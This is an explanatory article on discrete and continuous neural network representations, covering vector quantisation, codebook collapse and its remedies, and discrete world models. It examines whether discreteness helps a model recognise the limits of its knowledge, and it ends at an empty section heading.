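# Discrete and continuous representations in neural networks, and whether discreteness shows a model its limits

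## The claim that discreteness would show a model its limits

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training on examples sets the arithmetic that each layer performs. The numbers partway through the network that stand for the input are its representation of that input. How well a machine-learning system performs depends heavily on its representations. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review from the early years of deep learning, noted that engineers spent much of their effort designing them by hand. Deep networks learn them from data instead.

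Most networks learn continuous representations, which are vectors, or long lists of numbers, in which any entry can change by a tiny amount. Some researchers build networks that must pick each internal state from a finite list, and these discrete representations have proved useful for compressing and generating images and sound. Some writers also claim that a finite list would let a model detect the limits of its knowledge, because the model could detect when nothing on the list fits.

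### What makes a representation discrete

*Discrete and continuous representations and processing in deep learning* (Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens, 2021) defines a discrete representation as one that takes one of a finite or countably infinite number of distinct values. A continuous representation takes real-numbered values anywhere in a connected region of space. The finite case is the one that matters inside neural networks, where each allowed state is a code and the full list of codes is the codebook.

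They use a dog's fur as an example. The words "brown" and "white" offer two options, while a vector entry can take any value and so can encode every shade in between. Changing a continuous representation slightly gives a slightly different representation, whereas a slight change to the values that determine a discrete one either has no effect or switches it to another code.

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking every representation inside it is finite. A 16-bit number, for example, has 65,536 possible patterns. Weyl AI Research's *A Fistful of Errors* (2026) argues that theorists should stop treating networks as continuous functions and study the uneven grid of storable numbers itself. Treating vectors as continuous does no harm here, because a vector of a thousand 16-bit numbers has 2 to the power of 16,000 possible patterns, too many to list, and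 neighbouring patterns stand for nearly the same thing. A codebook, by contrast, is short enough to store, and two of its codes may have nothing in common.

Some representations fall between discrete and continuous. Wang and Utiyama (2024), in *To be Continuous, or to be Discrete, Those are Bits of Questions*, had a network label the phrases of a sentence with short strings of bits. With about 12 bits (4,096 possible strings), the network identified grammatical structure with competitive accuracy. Two strings can share most of their bits, so these codes keep some of the graded similarity of continuous vectors while remaining finite in number.

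Engineers often "quantise" a model to save memory by rounding its weights, the numbers fixed by training, from, say, 16 bits to 4. This makes the arithmetic coarser, but it does not restrict the model's representations, the numbers it computes afresh for every input, to a fixed list.

An ordinary language model is discrete at both ends and continuous in the middle. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector for each incoming token, and every later layer does arithmetic on vectors. At the end it computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, selects one, and adds it to the input before repeating the process. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of up to about 12,000 entries, according to Cartuyvels and colleagues. So each time a model writes a token, it reduces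 a large vector to one choice from its vocabulary. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, credits the continuous middle with much more expressive power than tokens have. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) found symbol-like structure inside it.

### Three boundaries that go by one name

"The limits of what a model knows" can mean at least three things. Suppose a supermarket scale uses a camera to name the fruit on it, and its maker trained it on photographs of bananas, apples, pears, lemons and limes.

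The category boundary separates two classes. A greenish lemon lies close to the boundary between lemon and lime, and slightly different lighting might change the model's answer. The familiarity boundary separates inputs that resemble the training photographs from inputs that do not. A dragon fruit and a glove left on the scale both lie beyond it.

The competence boundary separates the inputs that the scale labels correctly from those it labels incorrectly. Limes turn yellow when they ripen fully, and a yellow lime looks like many of the lemons in the training photographs. It is therefore familiar and far from any category boundary, but the scale mislabels it as a lemon. A banana in blue plastic film may resemble nothing in the training set and still be labeled correctly.

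Researchers often conflate these boundaries. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors meant to find unfamiliar inputs instead check for atypical internal features or an unconfident prediction. A detector that checks for unconfident predictions would flag the greenish lemon, which is familiar, and might well miss the glove, which is not.

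### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes the usual way to test detection of such inputs, which is to compute an uncertainty score for each input in a mix of familiar and OOD ones and see how well the scores separate the two groups. A detection score is a number that should be higher for more suspicious inputs, and the system raises a warning when the score exceeds a threshold.

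Here are five inputs to the scale, with invented scores:

| On the scale | Score | Like the training photographs? | Named correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Yellow lime | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Dragon fruit | 0.5 | no | no |
| Greenish lemon | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Glove | 0.9 | no | no |

With a threshold of 0.55, the scale flags the glove, misses the dragon fruit and wrongly flags the greenish lemon. With a threshold of 0.4, it also flags the dragon fruit, and the lemon is still the only false alarm.

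Because the verdict depends on the threshold, researchers usually report a figure that does not, such as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores above a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two unfamiliar and three familiar inputs make six pairs. The glove scores above all three familiar fruits, and the dragon fruit scores above the banana and the yellow lime but below the greenish lemon. The unfamiliar input therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

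Sorting the same five inputs by whether the scale named them correctly gives three wrong answers and two right ones. These again make six pairs, but the wrong answer has the higher score in only four of them, so the AUROC falls to 0.67. Because the AUROC can change with the boundary even when the scores stay the same, it means little unless the reader knows which boundary it refers to.

### What a native signal would be

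Proponents of the claim about discreteness want the architecture itself to supply the signal that shows a model its limits. Their claim is therefore stronger than the claim that someone could attach a detector to a discrete model.

*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) sorts out-of-distribution detectors into four families. Classification-based detectors mostly adjust a classifier's output probabilities to make them less overconfident. Density-based detectors fit a probability model to the training data and flag inputs that it finds improbable. Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from the typical features of each class. Reconstruction-based detectors use a network that rebuilds its input, and flag inputs that it rebuilds poorly. All four work on continuous models. If a discrete model also needed one of them,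 its warnings would not be evidence that discreteness shows a model its limits.

The barcode scanner at the same checkout does have a native signal. It looks up the digits in the shop's product list, and the lookup comes back empty if the number isn't there, so nobody had to train a detector. This works because the lookup requires an exact match and most 13-digit numbers don't belong to any product in the shop.

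*What Your Model Will Never Admit*, an essay on language models, proposes a similar idea. It argues that current models have "no structural place for non-knowledge" and should have a third basic value, Unknown, beside True and False. A statement would be Unknown when checking it takes more resources than the system currently has available. On this view, training a model to write "I don't know" would not count, because the model produces those words in the same way as any others. The essay describes itself as philosophical speculation and reports no experiment on a model, so it shows little beyond the fact that people hold the idea.

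A post on the forum LessWrong, *the case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, makes a narrower version of the claim. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model carries out in vectors instead of words.) The post argues that forcing each step into a token removes small noise and makes large errors stand out, so that a model can correct them, and that continuous vectors cannot offer this. This claim is about errors made during reasoning, and a model could catch all of them without recognizing that it never knew the answer.

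### The claim in numbered steps

Put as an argument, the claim runs as follows. The section named after each step puts that step to the test.

1. A continuous space has no gaps, so every point in it gets an interpretation, even a point that no training input ever produced. (*Why dividing a space into cells does not mark where knowledge ends*)
2. A discrete space has a list of valid states, and nothing off the list is a state at all. (*How to build a discrete layer, and how training fails*)
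3. So a discrete model can tell when nothing on the list fits. (*How to get a warning signal from a discrete model*)
4. When nothing on the list fits, the model has reached the limits of what it knows. (*How to test whether the warning signal is real*, and for language models *What language models show about knowing one's limits*)

Step 1 mixes geometry with meaning. It is true that another point lies between any two points, and that the later layers will compute an output from any vector they receive, but that output may not make sense. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that designers of image generators want "completeness", which means that any point sampled from the space decodes to something meaningful, and that they have to add constraints during training to get it. Without these constraints, the space has holes where the decoder produces nonsense. Adding them allows a point between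 two learned concepts to decode to a coherent new picture, such as a first-quarter moon in the example given there. A continuous space can therefore have meaningless regions, but it has no marker that sets them apart.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, since a codebook is a list, but its usefulness is less clear. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) criticizes continuous representations for having no built-in vocabulary, and proposes a discrete layer between a model and the people trying to read it. An observer can use this layer to name the model's state, but the name doesn't show whether that state is right for the input.

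Most of the difficulty is in step 3. The barcode lookup can fail because it requires an exact match. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (Dieleman, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes vector quantisation, the most popular way of making a network discrete, as replacing each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook. A nearest entry always exists, so the glove gets whichever code is closest. For "nothing fits" to be a possible outcome, the designer has to add something, such as a limit on how far away the nearest entry may be.

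Step 4 can fail even if step 3 holds. The yellow lime fits the lemon code very well.

### The older dispute between symbols and networks

The intuition behind the claim predates these models. Early symbolic artificial intelligence programs applied explicit rules to discrete symbols, and could derive from a set of premises what followed and what could never hold. A grammar likewise sorts strings of words into legal and illegal. The corresponding theory of the mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical view, treats the mind as something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language. Connectionism, which modeled thought with neural networks, challenged this view. *Looking forward* (2025), a paper on linguistic theory, dates the question's prominence to the 1980s.

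In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known attack on neural networks. They argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and that a symbolic system guarantees this by construction while the networks of the time did not. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judge that this gap is now smaller than ever, although misspellings and changes of tone can still alter what a language model does. They also observe that language models write new sentences that mostly follow the rules of syntax but contain factual errors. A false sentence, such as "Limes are a kind of pear", can be perfectly grammatical. This is a problem for the claim that discreteness would show a model its limits, because few things in language are as rule-bound as syntax, and a good command of it has not stopped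 models from stating falsehoods.

Cartuyvels and colleagues favour combining discrete symbols with continuous vectors. In their account, symbols are a compressed version of the world. They allow exact and efficient processing, they are easy to inspect, and a finite vocabulary with some redundancy makes a garbled message easier to recover. But the compression discards nuance and context, which is why purely symbolic systems failed outside toy worlds. Vectors keep the nuance and can be learned from data, but they are weak at abstraction and composition. That criticism dates from 2021, and later language models have weakened it. Cartuyvels and colleagues doubt that a discrete code would work as the only intermediate stage where meaning matters, because too much would be lost. In support of mixtures, they cite experiments in which networks with discrete external memories often outperformed networks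 with continuous ones.

They give two reasons for wanting discrete components: machines have to communicate with people, and discreteness might repair particular weaknesses of continuous systems, such as poor composition. Neither reason concerns recognising ignorance, so their case does not support the claim about limits. They also note that discrete components are hard to train, because training follows gradients, which measure how the error changes when a number changes slightly, and a discrete function has no gradient to follow.

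## How to build a discrete layer, and how training fails

Step 2 of the claim is that a discrete model has a list of valid states. In most discrete networks, training produces this list along with the rest of the network, and often does so badly.

Most later work builds on the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that reduces an input to a small representation and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. A VQ-VAE adds a codebook lookup between the two.

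### Encoder, lookup, decoder

1. The encoder turns the input x into a vector z.
2. The lookup measures the distance from z to every code in the codebook and replaces z with the nearest one, c.
3. The decoder computes a reconstruction x̂ from c alone.

Suppose the codebook holds three codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder puts out (0.9, 0.2). The squared distance to (1, 0) is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The squared distances to the other two codes are 1.45 and 3.65, so the decoder receives (1, 0). It never receives the original vector, or the 0.05 that measures how rough the match was. (Whether that discarded distance could serve as a warning is a matter for *How to get a warning signal from a discrete model*.)

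An image encoder outputs a grid of vectors, and the discrete layer looks up a code for each one separately. In the *NSVQ* experiments (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid of codes, each chosen from 65,536 options. Each code takes 16 bits, so the whole image fits into 512 bytes, compared with about 49,000 for the raw pixels. A second network can then learn which codes tend to occur together and generate new images by producing codes, much as a language model produces tokens.

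Van den Oord and colleagues also wanted to avoid "posterior collapse", in which a powerful decoder learns to ignore the representation. In codebook collapse, by contrast, the decoder uses the codes but the network selects only a few of them.

### The three losses

Training minimises the sum of three quantities. In the formulas, sg[ ] stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as a constant.

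| Loss | Formula | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖x − x̂‖² | The encoder and the decoder, so that the rebuilt input matches the original |
| Codebook | ‖sg[z] − c‖² | The selected code, towards the encoder output |
| Commitment | β‖z − sg[c]‖² | The encoder output, towards the selected code |

With β = 1, the codebook and commitment losses both equal 0.05 in the example, but they act on different vectors. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook loss moves the code from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04), and the commitment loss pushes the encoder output from (0.9, 0.2) towards (0.92, 0.16). The codes (0, 1) and (−1, 0) do not move, because neither loss includes them.

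Over many inputs, the codebook loss pulls each code towards the average of the encoder outputs in its cell. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun et al., 2026) proves that with a fixed encoder and suitably shrinking steps, this procedure converges to a solution of k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. The commitment loss is there because the encoder is not fixed, and the reconstruction loss can keep driving its outputs further apart. *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (Zeng and Shi, 2026) describes β as the control on that expansion.

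### Why rounding blocks the gradient

Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying the slopes of the layers it passes through. If any layer's slope is zero, the layers before it receive no training signal.

The lookup has a slope of zero almost everywhere. If the encoder output changes from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.91, 0.2), the nearest code is still (1, 0), so the decoder receives the same vector and the error doesn't change. At the edge of the cell, where the two coordinates are equal, the decoder's input jumps to (0, 1) and the slope is undefined. Without a workaround, the encoder would learn nothing from the reconstruction loss.

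The usual way out is the straight-through estimator, which pretends during the backward pass that the lookup did nothing. Bengio, Léonard and Courville gave it that name in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They applied it to units that output either 0 or 1. In a VQ-VAE, the layer passes on

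z + sg[c − z]

In the example, this is (0.9, 0.2) + (0.1, −0.2) = (1, 0), so the decoder still receives the code. But training treats the second term as a constant, so the gradient at the code passes to the encoder output unchanged.

That gradient is wrong, and Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased from the start. They noted that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that nothing guarantees this through several layers. In a VQ-VAE, for example, suppose the reconstruction would be best if the first coordinate were 0.95, and the error is the squared difference from that value. At the encoder's output of 0.9, the slope is −0.1, so training should raise the output. But the encoder receives the slope at the code's value of 1.0, which is +0.1, so training lowers the output, moving it away from 0.95.

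In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues show that this mismatch is, to a first approximation, the rounding error, c − z, multiplied by the curvature of the decoder's loss. In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) also show that if the loss is smooth, the squared gradient error is at most a constant times the squared quantisation distance. The gradient error is therefore smaller when the codes lie close to the encoder outputs.

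A newer substitute for the straight-through estimator is the "rotation trick", which rotates and rescales the gradient by the same amounts that would carry z onto c. Morita (2026), in *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices*, tested both methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the rotation trick used fewer codes than the straight-through estimator in all three set-ups and had a higher reconstruction error in each. His tests don't support the improvement over the straight-through estimator that he credits to the trick's inventors.

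### Other ways to make a layer discrete

**Categorical choice with Gumbel-softmax.** The network can treat the choice of a code as a draw from a probability distribution. The exact way to draw is to add random noise to the logarithm of each code's probability and take the code with the highest total. Taking the highest again has no useful slope, so Jang, Gu and Poole, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), replaced it with a smooth weighting. If code m has probability π and receives noise g, its weight is

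exp((log π + g) / τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all codes

The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favor the best-matching code. Suppose the same three codes are weighted by how well each lines up with (0.9, 0.2), without noise. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At τ = 0.1 they are 0.999, 0.001 and almost 0, which is nearly a hard choice. At τ = 10 they are almost equal.

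An advantage of this method is that every code gets some weight, and so some gradient. The disadvantage is that the layer isn't really discrete while it trains. At τ = 1 the decoder receives the blend (0.50, 0.30), which is not on the list, so step 2 of the claim holds for such a layer only once it selects a single code. Morita reports that lowering the temperature on a good schedule is hard in practice. Zeng and Shi say that relaxations of this kind generally give poorer reconstructions, though that seems too sweeping. Morita also tested a version that selects a single code on the forward pass and uses the smooth weights only for the gradient. With an added term rewarding even use of the codebook, this version had lower reconstruction error than the plain straight-through estimator in two of three set-ups.

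**Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ)**, introduced by Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, replaces the learned codebook with a fixed one. The encoder outputs only a few numbers, typically fewer than ten, and the layer rounds each to one of a small set of fixed values. The codebook is every combination of those values. For example, four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 codes, or about 10 bits.

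*Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, gives the rounding rule for L levels: squash the number z into a fixed range with (L/2) × tanh(z), then round to the nearest integer. For five levels, 0.9 becomes 1.79 and rounds to 2, while 0.2 becomes 0.49 and rounds to 0. The vector (0.9, 0.2) thus turns into the code (2, 0), one of 25. (For an even number of levels this formula gives one value too many, so the grid needs a half-step offset.)

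FSQ still needs the straight-through estimator, because rounding has no useful gradient either. But it needs no codebook or commitment loss, and because its codes are fixed, they cannot lag behind the encoder as it changes. Mentzer and colleagues report competitive results in image generation and several other vision tasks. A related method, lookup-free quantisation, allows only two values per number and can still leave most of its codes unused. In tests by Zeng and Shi, it used 0.8% of 16,384 codes. Usage rose to 100% when they added a term that rewards using the codes evenly.

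**Product and residual quantisation** both build a large codebook out of small ones. Product quantisation cuts the vector into pieces and looks up each piece in its own codebook. Two codebooks of 256 entries each give 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, but the model stores only 512 entries.

Residual quantisation looks up the code nearest to the whole vector, then looks up the code nearest to the remainder. In the example, the first lookup leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2). If a second codebook contains (−0.1, 0.1), the sum of the two codes is (0.9, 0.1), and the squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01. More stages reduce the error further but require more codes per vector.

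**Attractor dynamics.** The methods so far build discreteness in, but in *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* (Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023), it emerges from a continuous process. The network encodes an input as a vector and updates it repeatedly, with some randomness at each step. Training shapes the updates so that the vector drifts into one of many basins, as a marble settles into one of the dips in a tray. Each basin surrounds the vector for one sequence of symbols, which the network then reads out. For a picture of a large red square at the top right, the vector most often ends near the one for the sequence that describes the picture, and almost never near the one for a heart.

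Nam and colleagues' reasons for avoiding a lookup table are mostly about the mind. A lookup table needs ready-made slots that a brain is unlikely to have, and it cannot explain why people keep a fading trace of what they saw even after they have sorted it into a category. They also cite experiments in which a small disturbance to a mouse's brain activity left its decision intact and a large one flipped it, as would happen in a system with basins. Another of their objections matters for whether discreteness shows a model its limits. Nothing makes a lookup table spread its choices over several codes when several fit, so it may represent uncertainty poorly. Their own model is interesting as an account of how symbols could arise, but they report only that it performs about as well as models with lookup tables, which gives an engineer little reason to switch.

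### Why most of the codes can end up unused

With plain vector quantisation, enlarging the codebook can make a model's distinctions coarser, because the model may end up using fewer codes. When Zeng and Shi enlarged the codebook of a standard image model from 1,024 to 10,240 codes, the number in use fell from 467 to 280.

Codes can fall out of use because each training step moves only the selected codes, while the encoder keeps changing. In the three-code example, suppose another input has encoder output (−1, 0.1). Its nearest code is (−1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.01. Training on other inputs then changes the encoder, and this input's output shifts to (−0.5, 0.6). The nearest code is now (0, 1), at a squared distance of 0.41, compared with 0.61 for (−1, 0). If no other input uses (−1, 0), that code stops moving and stays unused unless an encoder output shifts close enough to select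 it again.

In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues describe how this feeds on itself:

1. The encoder drifts, so the same input produces a different vector than before.
2. Codes that receive no updates lag behind.
3. Lagging codes lose their inputs and go dead.
4. The remaining codes have to cover more ground, so the rounding error grows.
5. A larger rounding error makes the straight-through gradient less accurate, which disturbs the encoder further.

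They tested this by training the encoder at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 times its normal learning rate, with everything else unchanged. With an unprotected codebook, faster learning increased drift, reduced the number of codes in use and eventually ruined the reconstructions. When they added a rule that also moves unselected codes, the encoder drifted just as readily but the codebook stayed in use. This is good evidence for steps 1 to 3. They did not measure the gradient error in this test, so step 5 rests on their derivation.

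Code usage can fall even when the codes start in good positions. Lu and colleagues tested whether poor starting positions were to blame by training an ordinary autoencoder to the end, using k-means to place the codes among the encoder's outputs, and only then switching on quantisation. Usage still declined. Zeng and Shi saw the same with a codebook for robot movements, where usage was full after a k-means start but fell to 10.89%.

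Drift can cause collapse, but collapse can also happen without it, so *Beyond Stationarity* probably goes too far in calling drift the root cause. Fang and colleagues compared quantisers on a frozen encoder, which cannot drift, and plain vector quantisation used just 0.2% of its 65,536 codes. A code that starts far from every encoder output will never be the nearest one, so it gets no updates even when nothing else moves. With or without drift, only selected codes learn. Chang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*, name this as the primary cause of collapse, alongside the biased gradient and a delay that makes each code follow the encoder output of the previous step.

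Dead codes also weaken step 2 of the claim. In the *NSVQ* comparison, a plain model with 65,536 codes used 1.4% of them on the test images. The other 64,600 or so are still valid codebook entries, and the decoder would compute a picture from any of them. With FSQ, the designer fixes the list of codes before training, so it can contain combinations that no training input produces. A state's presence on the list therefore means that the layer can output it, but not that it stands for anything the model has learned.

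### Remedies, and what they achieve

The older remedy for a dead code is to reset it to a recent encoder output. Most newer remedies are designed to update every code, whether or not the lookup selected it.

One way to keep codes in use is to make them update together. SimVQ, from 2024, computes the whole codebook by passing fixed vectors through a single trainable layer, so an update meant for one code shifts them all. Chang and colleagues found that codebook usage dropped with SimVQ when they gradually lowered the learning rate. Their VQBridge replaces the single layer with a small transformer. The builder can discard the transformer after training, so the finished model runs no slower. TransVQ, one of two methods in *Beyond Stationarity*, also makes the codes update together.

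Another method, NS-VQ, also from *Beyond Stationarity*, pulls unselected codes towards each encoder output, the nearer ones more strongly. Its successor, NSVQ, also replaces dead codes, then freezes the encoder once the commitment loss has not improved for ten passes through the data. The decoder then adapts to the frozen encoder, and a last round of training sharpens the images. On ImageNet, Lu and colleagues found that the pull on neighbouring codes by itself raised code usage from 1.4% to 99.1%.

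Zeng and Shi's FlowVQ trains a small extra network to model where the encoder outputs lie, and uses it to place the codes so that each covers a roughly equal share of the outputs. This added 15.6% to training time in one robotics model. Morita softens the choice of code, as Gumbel-softmax does, and adds a penalty unless every code has at least a few inputs assigned almost entirely to it. Fang and colleagues tested two methods, Wasserstein VQ and MMD VQ, that match the overall distribution of the codes to that of the encoder outputs.

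| Remedy | Codes in the codebook | Share used | Share used by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQBridge (Chang and colleagues) | 16,384 | 100% | 5.9% |
| NS-VQ and TransVQ (Lu and colleagues, *Beyond Stationarity*) | 8,912 | 100% | 0%, after rounding |
| NSVQ (Lu and colleagues, *NSVQ*) | 65,536 | 100% | 1.4% |
| FSQ, as tested in *NSVQ* | 64,000 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour penalty (Morita) | 8,196 | 100% | 1.7% |
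| FlowVQ (Zeng and Shi) | 16,384 | 100% | 2.8% |
| Wasserstein VQ and MMD VQ (Fang and colleagues) | 65,536 | 99.6% and 99.9% | 0.2% |

The rows come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Most of the figures come from the people who invented each method, though outside comparisons support some of them. The *NSVQ* comparison finds 100% usage at 65,536 codes for Chang and colleagues' method, and both that comparison and Morita's find 100% usage for SimVQ. The weakness that Chang and colleagues saw in SimVQ therefore seems to depend on how it is trained. As of late 2026, there are several ways to keep a codebook in use, at least on standard image benchmarks.

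### How a builder would notice

The basic check is to run held-out data through the model and count how many different codes appear. Lu and colleagues count a code as used if it appears even once in the test set, so a model could score 100% while relying on a small fraction of its codes for nearly everything.

Entropy detects this because it measures how evenly the model uses its codes. With 16,384 codes, the maximum is 14 bits. Zeng and Shi report 13.97 bits for FlowVQ and 8.71 bits for the standard model without the extra term for even use. A model that used about 420 codes equally often would also have an entropy of 8.71 bits.

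Code usage below 100% doesn't prove collapse either. On a small set of crystal structures, Zeng and Shi placed 8,192 codes by k-means on the training data, and the evaluation set used only 7,408 of them because it didn't cover everything in the training data. A drop in usage during training is stronger evidence of collapse than low usage at the end.

Lu and colleagues track two further signs on a fixed set of images. One is encoder drift, the average change in the encoder's output for the same image between two checkpoints. The other is churn, the share of image positions that switch to a different code in that time. Both rose as the unprotected models in their stress test collapsed, but they also rose in the protected models, which were fine. High drift and churn are therefore a reason to check code usage, but are not enough to diagnose collapse.

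Training can also fail when every code is used. Morita tested a common regulariser that rewards even use of the codebook, averaged over many inputs. With a plain softmax, the network used all 1,024 codes, but its reconstruction error was more than twice that of the best alternatives. It had satisfied the regulariser by spreading each input over nearly all the codes. For a quarter of the image positions, the choice was as diffuse as an even split among at least 910 codes. The finished model has to pick a single code, so its decoder receives input quite unlike what it was trained on.

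### Vector, product or scalar?

If usage is an unreliable guide, builders need another measure for choosing a method. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed distortion, the average squared quantisation distance. Distortion is only comparable between methods that use the same number of bits. An image encoded as T codes, each from a codebook of K, takes T × log₂ K bits. Fang and colleagues gave every method 512 codes from a codebook of 65,536, or 8,192 bits per image. They also had every method quantise the output of the same frozen encoder, because doubling the scale of the vectors alone would quadruple the distortion.

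In theory, the best vector quantiser is never worse than the best product quantiser, which is never worse than the best scalar quantiser. This is because a vector quantiser can put its codes anywhere, while a product quantiser's codes have to combine entries from its smaller codebooks and a scalar quantiser's codes have to form a grid. The gap is widest when the data fill only a small part of the space. Suppose all the encoder outputs lie evenly along the diagonal of a square, and there are 16 codes. A 4 by 4 grid has only four cells on the diagonal, so the other twelve codes go unused. A vector quantiser can put all 16 codes on the diagonal, which makes the steps four times finer and the squared error 16 times smaller.

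The measurements followed the same order. The lowest distortion was 0.201 for vector quantisation, 0.209 for product and 0.231 for scalar. After the decoder had adapted to each quantiser, their rFID scores were 0.86, 0.93 and 1.07. rFID measures how far the statistics of rebuilt images differ from those of the originals, so lower is better. Across the 13 methods, the rank correlation with rFID was 0.996 for distortion and −0.540 for codebook usage. Fang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the lowest possible distortion uses all its codes, but full usage can still leave distortion high.

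The evidence for using distortion as the measure looks solid, but the evidence for vector quantisation is weaker than the ranking suggests. The two methods that reached 0.201 come from earlier papers by Fang and several of the same colleagues. Without those two methods, the best vector quantiser scores 0.217, which is worse than the best product quantiser. The frozen encoder may also have favoured vector quantisation, since it came from a model that used a vector quantiser. However, the order was the same when they quantised raw pixels without an encoder.

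Codebook collapse increases distortion much more than the choice between well-trained methods does. Compared with the best vector quantiser, the best scalar quantiser had about 15% more distortion, FSQ had about 35% more, and plain vector quantisation, with 0.2% of its codes in use, had 110% more. A builder who doesn't want to maintain a learned codebook can use a fixed grid, which loses some accuracy but far less than a collapsed codebook does.

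## Where discrete codes perform better than continuous vectors, and where worse

Rounding a vector to the nearest code in a codebook loses information, but it may simplify the task for the rest of the network, which then has to handle only a limited set of states. Whether this improves performance overall depends on the task. The effect is also hard to measure, because replacing a continuous layer with a discrete one usually also changes the size of the representation, the format of its numbers and the training loss.

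### World models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so they can test plans without acting on them. DreamerV2, one such agent, scored higher on Atari games with discrete representations than with continuous ones. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) tried to find out why.

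Meyer and colleagues trained several autoencoders on a million steps of random wandering through small grid worlds, then froze each one and trained a small world model on its representations. An ordinary autoencoder produced continuous vectors, and a VQ-VAE produced codes, which they gave to the world model as one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry per code, with a 1 for the selected code and 0 everywhere else. The codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) from the earlier example would become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). To score each world model, they ran it for 30 steps and compared how often the agent visited each state in the model and in the real environment.

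In an empty room, the one-hot and continuous world models were both nearly perfect. In a room divided by a wall, the agent simulated by the continuous model rarely made it through the gap. In a room with a locked door, the continuous model was poor at predicting the agent picking up the key or passing through the door. The one-hot model predicted these events more accurately, though the training data contained few of them because random wandering seldom produces them.

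The advantage disappeared when the world model had more than a certain number of hidden units, and all the representations worked equally well. As the world model shrank below that size, performance fell faster with continuous vectors. Enlarging the continuous vector from 256 to 9,216 entries, to match the one-hot vectors, did not help. The discrete codes therefore seem to have reduced the capacity needed in the network that takes them as input.

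To check whether the VQ-VAE did better only because it stored more useful information than the ordinary autoencoder, Meyer and colleagues took a single VQ-VAE and gave its codes to one world model as one-hot vectors and to another as codebook vectors. With 64 codes of 64 numbers each, the two formats had the same shape and held the same information. The world model given one-hot vectors was far more accurate. The two models trained on different losses, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since changing the loss of a one-hot model had made little difference in an earlier test. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from one-hot vectors being binary and sparse (mostly zeros), not necessarily from their being discrete.

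The experiment shows that the format matters, but it can't rule out that discreteness matters too, because both formats are discrete. A third autoencoder in the same paper gives a better test, because its representation is sparse but continuous. It turns each number into an almost one-hot vector whose entries can still vary smoothly. Meyer and colleagues gave agents each type of representation and rearranged the walls and objects every 40,000 or 100,000 steps, so that the agents had to keep adapting. The table gives the average reward per layout, with 95% confidence intervals.

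| Representation | Room with a wall | Room with a locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| One-hot codes | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

Sparsity without discreteness gave about two-thirds of the gain from one-hot codes in the room with a wall, and just over a third in the room with a locked door. The rest could come from the entries being binary or from discreteness, and the experiments don't separate the two. More sparsity isn't always better, since seven zeros for every 1 worked best with model size held fixed.

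The VQ-VAE, which produces the one-hot codes, learned more slowly than the other autoencoders. When the autoencoder and agent trained together from the start, its agents did worst of all those with an autoencoder. The agents in the table started learning to act only after their autoencoders had trained. Meyer and colleagues reasonably argue that an agent that will keep adapting over a long life can tolerate the slow start, but an agent that has to learn one fixed task quickly may not be able to.

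### Codebook vectors or one-hot vectors?

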